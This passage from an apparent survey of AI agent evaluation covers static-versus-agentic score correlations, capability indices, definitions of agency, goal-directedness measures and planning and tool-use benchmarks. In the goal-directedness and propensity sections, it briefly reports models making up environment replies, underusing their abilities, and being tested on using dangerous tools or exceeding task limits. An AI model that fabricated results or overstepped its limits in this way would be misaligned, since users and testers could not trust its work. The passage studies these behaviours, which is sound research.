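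Calculated directly from the tables in the same paper, the ordinary correlation between the models' average static and agentic scores is 0.69 when each agent has only the tools meant for its task. It falls to 0.46 in the "general" setting, where every agent sees the tools for all the tasks. Neither figure is precise, because there are only ten models, and leaving out GPT-5 alone reduces the 0.46 to 0.21. Even so, "hardly any connection" is too strong a description of these data.

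The reasoning tasks require calculations based on long documents and need no tools, so they are already close to a static test. Across the ten models, scores on these tasks correlate with MRCR scores at 0.80 when the model sees only the task. In the general setting, where the same questions come with a large set of irrelevant tools, the correlation drops to 0.18, mostly because Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the highest MRCR score, falls from 61.3% to 24.0% on the tasks. Its ability to find information in a long text was evidently not enough to maintain its score when the tools were added.

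### Why the results differ

The correlation between static and agentic scores depends on how much the compared models differ, as well as on how closely the two tests are related. Suppose the scores correlate at 0.90 across models ranging from weak old ones to strong new ones. The static score then accounts for 0.90², or 81%, of the variance in agentic scores, and the remaining 19% is scatter that it cannot predict.

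Now compare only recent models, whose static scores have a quarter of the original spread, as measured by the standard deviation. Variance goes with the square of the spread, so the predictable part shrinks to 0.81/16, or 0.051. The scatter stays at 0.19. The static score now accounts for 0.051/0.241, or 21%, of the variance, and the correlation is √0.21, or 0.46. The relation between the tests has not changed, and a prediction for any one model is as accurate as before. (The calculation assumes a straight-line relation with equal scatter throughout.)

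Epoch AI's analysis of correlations between benchmarks includes one benchmark that covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models so far apart rank in the same order on almost any test, so this benchmark correlates highly with others. Another covers only models released since December 2024, and different benchmarks may well rank those in different orders. Before citing a correlation as evidence of validity, an auditor should therefore check that the models behind it are as similar to each other as the ones the reader wants to compare.

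Qin and colleagues compared models released within about a year of each other, so restricted range probably explains a good part of their weak correlations. Small samples make the correlations imprecise as well. If a study of 12 models finds a correlation of 0.46, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.82. Saturation also narrowed the spread of static scores. Most scores on MMLU and GSM8K fell between 80 and 90, close enough that noise can change how the models rank, while scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from about 20 to over 60.

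Most of the correlations were negative, which is more likely to reflect specialisation than restricted range or chance. Models of similar general ability differ largely in what their developers concentrated on, and a developer who put more effort into agentic coding may have put less into mathematics. Restricted range weakens a positive correlation but doesn't make it negative. Chance could produce a run of negative values, but only because all the comparisons reuse the same few models.

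Using base models made this worse because developers trained each model further between the static test and the agentic one. This training differed between developers and often included practice as an agent. The result is useful for deciding whether to continue an expensive training run based on the model's MMLU score, but it is weak evidence about whether a finished model's static scores predict its performance as an agent.

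Restricted range cannot explain the whole difference between the studies, because the 14 models in *PACE* were also recent and mostly strong. Another possible explanation is that Song and colleagues chose individual questions, while the other two studies used whole-benchmark scores. An average over all of MMLU includes thousands of questions that every recent model answers correctly, which do not help rank the models. Choosing questions that separate the models in the right order should help. However, Song and colleagues did not compare their 100 questions with ordinary benchmark averages for the same models, so we don't know how much it helps.

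Qin and colleagues provide some support for the same explanation. They wrote nearly 6,000 new static questions, based largely on records of successful work by people and agents. In a typical question, the model sees the first steps of a task and must choose the next step or write the next command. Base models' scores on these questions had a strong positive correlation with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. That result is less surprising because some of the questions come from the same collection of software issues as SWE-bench Verified, but the questions about web research also correlated strongly. A test can therefore predict agentic scores even if it uses a single-response format.

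### Whether 14 models are enough

Choosing 100 questions out of 44,238 on the basis of 13 models risks overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the data that will not recur. With 13 models, a question whose scores had nothing to do with agentic ability would still show a rank correlation stronger than 0.7, positive or negative, about 1% of the time. If all 44,238 questions were like that, roughly 440 would pass this threshold, more than four times as many as the method needs. The true number of accidental matches is different, because real questions are not pure noise and many have tied scores. Still, a strong correlation across 13 models is not enough reason to trust a question.

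The held-out tests are meant to detect overfitting. When Lasso was fitted to all 14 models, it reproduced their SWE-bench Verified scores with an error of 0.00 points. Averaged over the four benchmarks, its rank correlation was 0.99 for models used in fitting and 0.46 for held-out models. For *PACE*, the same figures were 0.91 and 0.81. *PACE* also overfits, but much less, and it keeps most of its accuracy on a model that was not used to choose the questions.

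Eleven of the 14 models have a close relative in the set. For example, it includes both GPT 5.2 and GPT 5.2 Codex, and both Kimi K2 and K2.5. When one model is left out, its relative's results are still used to choose the questions, which may make the left-out model easier to predict. Leaving out all of a developer's models at once would be a harder test, and would better show how well the method predicts the performance of a new company's model.

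Song and colleagues also use held-out models to tune settings, including the weight λ. If these same models supply the reported results, those results somewhat overstate how well the method predicts. The paper gives no error bars, but for a correlation of 0.67 across 14 models, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 0.9. The result for SWE-bench Verified also depends heavily on randomly redrawing the tasks. Without this step, the rank correlation is only 0.39.

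The agentic scores all come from one scaffold, OpenHands, so there is no evidence yet that the same questions would predict results with another scaffold. Song and colleagues recommend updating the set of models regularly, because the predictions may fail for a model built or trained in a substantially different way.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another way to connect static and agentic tests is to assume that one general ability affects scores on both, and to estimate it from all available scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It is designed to compare models that never took the same test. Benchmarks saturate within a few years, so an old model and a new one may have no informative scores in common. But models released between them have taken both the older and newer tests, and their results show how much harder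 the newer ones are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, calls this "stitching" benchmarks together.

The index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together. Here each item is a whole benchmark. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

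where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that says how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, and different slopes. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35.

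A statistical program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that make the observed scores most plausible, and it reports a 90% interval for each model. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the bottom or top of the range are little help in estimating ability.

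An index that gives each model a single score works well only if scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, and they largely do. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across the benchmarks in its correlation analysis. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch's index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks that go into it, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96. Two benchmarks that each correlate at 0.90 with a common factor would correlate at 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81, even if they had nothing else in common. That is higher than the observed median of 0.73, so general capability alone could account for most of the agreement between benchmarks. The comparison is rough because each benchmark helps to determine the index it is compared with.

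Other researchers have found the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports strong positive correlations among 14 benchmarks for models released between 2019 and 2025. The number of further factors is less certain. The *ADELE technical blog* lists studies that found one, two and three, and attributes the disagreement to changes in the models tested and to benchmark sets that are too narrow.

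Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* is the most useful analysis of how static and agentic scores are related. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that vary most between models. The first component captures about half of the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly even: GPQA Diamond, a static test, has a weight of 0.30, and SWE-bench Verified, an agentic one, has 0.23. This means that models that do better on static tests generally do better on agentic ones too. Many models were missing scores on some benchmarks, and the analysis estimated those scores from similar models, which may make the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is.

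The second component is small and only borderline significant, but it separates much of the agentic testing from the rest. It has large positive weights for benchmarks on office work, computer use and a factory-building game, and negative weights for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, which explains the paper's title. This kind of specialisation could produce negative correlations among models with similar general capability, because the second component then accounts for more of the remaining differences in their scores.

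Later data are consistent with this. Epoch AI also calculates versions of the index for mathematics and for software engineering. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude models have done better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than their general index suggests. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since it was under one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. These versions of the index cannot show whether one field is progressing faster than another, because the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

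Someone choosing a coding agent should therefore look at coding results as well as the general index. Epoch AI's *FAQ* points out that a highly specialised model can have a low index and still be very good in its own field. The index also does not show how well static tests alone predict agentic performance, because it includes agentic benchmarks.

### Predicting a score and measuring the same thing

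A correlation can show that static scores predict agentic ones, but showing that both measure the same ability requires different evidence, about what causes the scores. It is easy to infer the second claim from the first without that evidence. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, for instance, takes the single factor it finds as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same underlying construct.

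Epoch AI describes two situations that would produce nearly the same table of scores. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so any improvement in it raises every score. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate and each must be improved separately, but developers improve them all at once because customers want all of them. A static test could predict agentic scores in either case. In the contingent case, however, the prediction would fail if a developer stopped working on one of the abilities, because scores that depend on that ability would stop rising while the others continued to rise.

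Epoch AI treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Testing models on an unusual task that no developer had trained for would be more informative, because it would show whether results still followed general capability. Such a test is hard to arrange because outsiders do not know what the training data contain.

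The questions that *PACE* selects show that a question can help predict a benchmark score without measuring the skill the benchmark tests. Of the 100 questions chosen to predict SWE-bench Verified, a text-only test of fixing code, 34 are about images of web pages, 29 are visual puzzles, and only seven involve writing code. Song and colleagues explain that most of the 14 models can already handle the coding questions, so these no longer separate one model from another. The method also accepts questions with a negative correlation, which weaker agents answer correctly more often than stronger ones.

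This matters most when people act on the score. A developer who trained a model on visual puzzles would raise its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified without making it any better at fixing bugs. Song and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest keeping the questions private or changing them regularly. Their method is better suited to screening, such as deciding which of 50 training checkpoints deserve a full agentic test, than to choosing between two closely matched models. It orders 79% of model pairs correctly on SWE-bench Verified, but that figure includes pairs that are far apart, and accuracy is presumably lower for those that are nearly equal.

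To check whether two benchmarks measure the same ability, a researcher can remove the effect of general capability from both sets of scores, as Kearns did with model size, and see whether they still correlate. The estimate of general capability should exclude the benchmark being tested, or the benchmark will partly predict itself. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) does this in a study of 421 model configurations by re-estimating the factors each time without the benchmark to be predicted. It finds that tests of structure and tests of prediction give conflicting results for benchmarks of economically useful work, so a researcher who runs only one kind of test could be wrong about what the other would show.

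Researchers can also change one thing and see whether both scores move. If the static and agentic tasks share an ability, training a model on the static task should improve its agentic performance. Changing the scaffold but keeping the same model can shift an agentic score considerably, as it did for GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified. The model's score on a static test without tools stays the same, so researchers cannot predict the shift from that score alone.

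## Defining agency so that it can be tested

A benchmark is called agentic because of its format, but that does not make its score a measure of agency. Checking how well a set of tasks covers agency requires a definition, and developers do not agree on one. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI, which defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, which requires that the language model direct its own process and use of tools. A program that processes invoices by calling a language model at each of six fixed steps could be an agent by OpenAI's definition but not by Anthropic's, because a programmer chose the steps. A tester who uses OpenAI's definition can count finished tasks, while one who uses Anthropic's must also find out what determined the order of the work.

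### Three accounts of agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree. In their account, four characteristics increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world with no human in between.
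- Goal-directedness: it acts as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

A search engine has little agency in this sense, because someone writing a literature review still has to choose the queries, read the papers and compile the notes. A system that takes only the topic and returns the review has more agency. Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues say these robots lack agency because their actions affect only the product they are making.

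Chan and colleagues do not give scales for these characteristics, but a tester could construct some. For underspecification, the tester could remove details from the instructions one at a time and record how quickly the success rate falls. For directness, they could measure the share of consequential actions that take effect without anyone's approval. Their account leaves out how reliably the system succeeds and how many kinds of work it can do. Directness depends on the deployment as well as the model, since it rises when an operator removes an approval step.

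Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, include breadth. They compare seven definitions from computer science and derive four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is acting without external direction, and efficacy is the power to perceive and change an environment. Goal complexity runs from a single direct aim to many subgoals that the agent must balance and put in order, and at the top level the agent also generates goals of its own. Generality is the range of tasks the agent can handle. They then draw up "agentic profiles" of four systems:

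| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The levels depend on the rater's judgement. Efficacy combines an agent's degree of control with the kind of environment, so limited control of a physical environment and comprehensive control of a simulated one both get a 3. AlphaGo gets a 1 because the rules of Go constrain it, but a rater who regarded its mastery of the board as comprehensive control would give it a 3. Before anyone uses these levels as measurements, independent raters should rate the same systems to see whether they agree. The levels also leave out reliability. Two coding agents could have the same profile even if one fixes nine bugs in ten and the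 other fixes two in ten.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) raise a problem for any measurement of agency. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer can apply each condition only after making a choice that the system does not determine. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C can be described as having the goal of doing so. More formally, a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot establish the goal.

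This account does not produce a score, but it implies that testers should report their frame of reference with any score, including where they draw the agent's boundary. If the boundary encloses only the model, a new scaffold changes the environment. If it also encloses the scaffold, a new scaffold makes a different agent, so GPT-4o's two scores on SWE-bench Verified belong to two agents. Abel and colleagues do not say how to choose a frame, and they acknowledge that they have no formal proof. Their conclusion does not rule out measurement. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and people measure it without difficulty once they have agreed on one. A benchmark already fixes much of the frame by stating the goal and supplying the tools.

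### Ability, disposition and granted autonomy

Suppose a coding agent never runs a project's tests before submitting its patch. The reason may be its ability (it cannot run them), its disposition to use that ability (it can, but doesn't unless someone tells it to), or the autonomy people have granted it (the operator has not given it permission to run commands). Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the score alone does not show which one is right.

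A test can isolate disposition by making ability irrelevant. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives models ready-made tools that simulate dangerous capabilities, then puts them under pressure to finish a task. Using the dangerous tool takes no special skill, so a model that avoids it has declined to use it. A test can also measure both properties on matched tasks. *ScopeBench* (2026) runs 30 tasks with and without limits on what the agent may do. Raw capability ranged from 12.2% to 81.1% across models, and adherence to the limits from 34.4% to 86.7%. The two diverged in this pilot, so a capability score cannot replace a test of adherence.

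Ability and disposition also differ in that more ability helps, or at least does no harm, whereas a disposition can be too strong or too weak. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious model and a reckless one both choose badly. The paper therefore replaces the usual rising curve of item response theory with a hill-shaped one, the product of a curve that rises at the lower limit of an "ideal band" and another that falls at the upper limit.

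Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether information about dispositions helps predict which questions a model will get right. On six benchmarks not designed around any disposition, it improved predictions for an unseen benchmark only slightly, by 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It gave no significant gain when the benchmark was already represented in the training data. They expect dispositions to matter more in long agentic tasks but have not tested this.

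Measuring granted autonomy requires records of use. Anthropic studied its coding agent, Claude Code, in a report reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to the summary in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. This growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may have learned to trust the agent, or given it different work.

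### Measuring goal-directedness by prediction

Researchers have gone furthest in measuring goal-directedness. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in prediction that comes from supposing that the system pursues a given goal, compared with supposing that it acts at random. The calculation has three steps:

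1. Model an agent that pursues the goal with some degree of consistency. In situation *s*, it chooses action *a* with a probability *p*_β(*a*|*s*) proportional to e^(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)), where *Q* is the value the action is expected to bring, including what follows from it. If β is zero, the choice is random. The larger β is, the more consistently the agent chooses the best action.
2. Find the β that best predicts what the real system does.
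3. Subtract the score that random guessing would get.

For decisions with *n* available actions, this gives

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln *p*_β(*a*|*s*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

where the sum runs over the decisions and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour.

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse with cheese to its left or right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always ran away from it would score the same, because β can be negative and the behaviour is just as predictable.

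MEG is best understood as the amount of evidence that a system pursues a goal. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to four. MEG for that goal fell even though the agent still behaved optimally, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The maximum possible MEG rises with the number of decisions, so raw scores from short and long tasks are not comparable.

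The measure is difficult to apply to language models. The tester must be able to run different strategies in the environment, and the computation may become intractable when there are many variables. The result also depends on which variables the goal can refer to. If the goal can refer to the system's own actions, any deterministic behaviour gets the maximum score, because one can always invent a goal of taking exactly those actions.

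The mouse that scored 0.19 may be only moderately interested in cheese, or it may always follow a sense of smell that is right 80% of the time. MEG cannot distinguish these cases because it does not measure ability separately.

### Comparing a task with its parts

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address this by measuring ability first. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

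GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R** − *R*₀)

Here *R* is the agent's average result on the whole task, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R** is the result the agent would get if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means the agent made full use of its abilities, so an agent with poor abilities can still score 1.

The hard part is estimating *R**. Everitt and colleagues used a text-based world of blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block any number of times, but the readings were noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. A simulation then added errors of that size to the true heights, picked the two blocks that appeared tallest, and recorded their tower's true height.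 *R** is the average of this height over 10,000 simulations. Three other tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build such towers despite random disruptions, and to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per setting. Most did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower.

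Goal-directedness also differed from performance. No model was perfect at building towers despite disruptions, but the two leading models scored close to 1 for goal-directedness because they did about as well as their separate skills predicted. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower but no better than the others at the whole task, so its goal-directedness score was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. Telling one model to "really go for it" helped, but much of the gap between its actual and predicted performance remained.

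These results come from a single toy environment and from models that are now old, so the method is more useful today than the scores. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but these often made up the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

### What a gap can mean

Suppose a task has ten independent steps, and an agent succeeds at each one 95% of the time when tested on it separately. Its predicted success on the whole task is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. If it actually succeeds 40% of the time, and an agent acting at random never does, its goal-directedness is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. The measured sub-skills do not explain the missing 20 points. It is tempting to conclude that the agent isn't trying hard enough, but there are several other possible explanations:

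- The step rate may be slightly wrong. A true rate of 91.2% would predict 40%, and an estimate based on 95 successes in 100 attempts has a margin of error of about four points.
- The list of sub-skills may be incomplete. If the agent must also work out how the steps fit together, and manages this two times in three, that accounts for the whole gap.
- Steps may be harder in context. A separate test starts from a clean state, whereas in the full task a minor flaw in step three may complicate step seven.
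- The growing transcript may degrade performance. Everitt and colleagues checked this by taking the Gemini models through the subtasks in one continuous conversation. The models generally did better than on the whole task, so length was not the full explanation, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception.
- The agent may be following other training. Developers may train models to be brief and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block 20 times.
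- The test may be at fault, for instance if the budget runs out or the grader rejects correct work.

Assuming independence can also understate a gap. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a success rate of 100% per step, and the other half are harder, with a rate of 90%. The average is still 95%, but the predicted success on whole tasks is (1 + 0.9¹⁰)/2, or 67%, so the shortfall would be 27 points instead of 20.

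Looking inside the model can help narrow down the explanations. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid. They trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the grid. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so a move that looks aimless may be sensible given a wrong belief about where things are. The agent was also sometimes distracted. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them.

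Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any of these methods can be objective. One problem they raise is that behaviour may fit several goals that differ only in detail, such as winning a tennis match and winning it within a certain time. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system. This objection is serious for anyone looking for goals that nobody assigned. It matters less for Everitt and colleagues' measure, which concerns a goal stated in the prompt and a result the tester has defined, but their score is not evidence about any other goals the model may have.

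### One score or a profile

A single agency score would make it easier to rank systems and track progress. Some evidence supports using one, since one general factor explains much of the variation in benchmark scores, and the models Everitt and colleagues tested kept roughly the same order across tasks. But this evidence concerns ability and the pursuit of assigned goals, and it does not show that systems that do better on these also respect limits more or are granted more autonomy.

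Adding Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels into a single total hides differences between systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets 13 and the Waymo car gets 14, although the first is a general assistant that works mostly through people and the second can only drive. The sum also assumes that a step from level 1 to level 2 is worth the same on every dimension, which nobody has established.

A total score would also imply that more agency is better, but whether it is depends on how agency is defined and what the agent is used for. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) gives credit for unprompted outreach and self-assigned objectives. A coding agent that fixes the bug it was given and then stops would get little credit, though many users want this behaviour. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) recommends separate measures instead of a total, including how well an agent judges when to act and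 whether it stays within its mandate.

A profile is therefore the better default, and it can be simple. For SWE-bench Verified, it would record substantial evidence of ability, but only at small to medium fixes in Python repositories. Underspecification varies because some issues already suggest a solution. Directness of impact is low because the agent changes only a copy of the code. Autonomy within the test is high, since nobody intervenes. The entry for disposition would be blank because the hidden tests check only the final patch, so they can't show whether a failed agent lacked the skill or stopped too early.

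## Measuring planning, tool use and persistence

Because a final patch does not show why an agent failed, researchers have built separate tests of planning, tool use and persistence. Static tests rarely require these abilities. Song and colleagues classified all four of their agentic benchmarks as requiring planning and recovery from errors. They classified only three of their 19 non-agentic benchmarks as requiring planning, two as requiring error recovery and one as requiring tool calling.

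### Planning

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, test it with puzzles of the kind used in the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning software. In one of them, a red block stands on a blue one and a yellow block stands on an orange one. The goal is to have the orange block on the red one. The model may move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The shortest plan has four steps:

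1. Unstack the yellow block from the orange one.
2. Put the yellow block on the table.
3. Pick up the orange block.
4. Stack the orange block on the red one.

GPT-4's plan had six steps because it also took the red block off the blue one and put it on the table. A program called a validator grades the plan by simulating it, checking that the rules allow each action in the current state and that the final state meets the goal. Both plans pass, so the model doesn't lose the point for differing from an answer key. PlanBench separately tests whether a model can find the shortest plan, and the six-step plan would fail that test.

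A model can produce a valid plan without being good at planning, because it may have seen a similar puzzle or reached the goal by luck. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests seven narrower skills in 13 domains. In one domain, eight people each hold an item and can swap. Zoe has a guitar and Dave has ice skates, and the model must say whether Zoe can trade her guitar for Dave's skates. In other questions, the model must say what an action would change, whether a situation can ever be reached, or which conditions must come true at some point in every successful plan.

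Newer language models have overturned the conclusion of several early studies that such models could not plan. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models without tools on 360 new tasks in eight domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best of three conventional planning programs, which had 30 minutes per task, solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none. The new set includes block puzzles with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps, while PlanBench's block puzzles have at most five blocks and shortest plans of at most 16 steps.

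Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string to test whether the models relied on familiar words. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, but never the other four. After the renaming, it solved seven fewer tasks in each of these two groups of domains, so recognising the puzzle does not seem to explain its score. Its results depend heavily on the domain. It solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions, but only 16 of 45 in Rovers, where the best planning program solved 34.

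The share of valid plans can hide large differences between models. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, report newer results, from June to September 2026, on PlanBench's prompts and some added domains. In a domain about satellite observations, three leading models tied:

| Model | Valid plans | Plans in which every action is legal | Legal plans that miss the goal |
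|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 74% | 35% |
| GPT 6 Sol | 39% | 97% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 54% | 15% |

Nearly all of GPT 6 Sol's failed plans obey the rules but do not reach the goal, whereas most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failed plans break a rule. A developer would need to fix different things in the two models, and an operator would face different risks.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68% of Corrêa and colleagues' larger tasks, so its 39% here cannot be a general measure of its planning ability. The two studies used different domains and prompts. Corrêa and colleagues described each task in a formal planning language and added two worked examples and a checklist of common mistakes. Armony and colleagues used four kinds of prompt, three in ordinary English. Across all their models, 57% of the satellite plans from the formal prompt were valid, compared with 3% to 17% from the English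 ones.

However, the 57% is probably too high, because the percentages leave out cases where the model timed out or its output contained no readable plan. These cases account for about a third of the 16,000 plans that Armony and colleagues expected. Five of the eight models produced almost no valid satellite plans, so if every model had contributed equally, the average for the formal prompt could not have exceeded about 40%. Anyone who wants to use a model as a planner should count a missing plan as a failure.

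Planning may itself involve more than one ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave open models with up to 27 billion parameters the 1,040 questions of ACPBench Hard, a version in which the model must write its own answer. They compared statistical models with one to four abilities. The one that best balanced fit and simplicity had two, and gave the probability of a correct answer as

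*p* = σ(*θ*₁ − *b*₁) × σ(*θ*₂ − *b*₂)

where *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are a model's abilities, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the question's difficulties, and σ turns each difference into a probability. One ability concerns which actions are possible now and what they change. The other concerns which situations can ever be reached and what every route to the goal must pass through. Because the probabilities multiply, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. If they are 0.90 and 0.30, the model answers 27% of such questions correctly, and raising the 0.90 to 0.99 only brings this to 30%.

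Larger models and written reasoning improved the ability to follow actions, but hardly affected the ability to judge what is reachable. For seven of the eight models that could use files to record explored states and dead ends, doing so gave no better overall accuracy than written reasoning alone. The evidence for two separate abilities is moderate. Including the second ability raised accuracy on held-out answers only from 84.7% to 86.1%, and the estimate of that ability depends heavily on one very difficult type of question. The leading closed models may also behave differently.

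### Revising a plan after a surprise

All these tests can score a plan without executing it. An agent also has to notice when events depart from its plan. PlanBench has a replanning test, but the prompt includes the unexpected change, so the model does not have to discover it.

Suppose an agent has completed the first two steps of the four-step plan when somebody moves the yellow block onto the red one. The agent can still pick up the orange block, but it cannot stack it on the red one. If it looks at the table before continuing, it needs four more actions: take the yellow block off, put it down, pick up the orange block and stack it. If it discovers the problem only when the last action fails, it is already holding the orange block and must first put it down. If it restarts the original plan from the beginning, it will fail at once, because the yellow block is no longer on the orange one.

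To test whether an agent can revise its plan, the tester should change the task partway through without telling the agent, then record when the agent first reacts, whether its new plan starts from the actual state, and whether it reaches the goal. The tester should also run the same task without the change, because a low score could otherwise mean that the agent could not solve the original task. In another run, the tester should tell the agent about the change. If the agent succeeds only when told, its problem is noticing changes, not making new plans.

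### Tool use

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used test of whether models can call software functions correctly. The model receives a user's request and descriptions of the available functions. For the request "Move my dentist appointment to Friday at 3 pm", the right answer might be a call to update_event with the appointment's name, the new day and the new time as arguments. The grader breaks the call down into an abstract syntax tree, a representation of its parts, and compares these with the accepted answer, ignoring differences in spacing. The method can cover thousands of functions because the grader doesn't need to run them.

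Some requests need several calls, and others need none because no available function fits. Patil and colleagues report that the best models excel at single-turn calls but still have difficulty with memory, decisions in changing situations and long tasks. The weights in version 4 of the benchmark reflect this. EvalScope's *bfcl v4* lists them as 40% for agentic tasks (web search and memory), 30% for conversations with several turns, 10% for each of two sets of single-turn calls, and 10% for recognising that no function fits.

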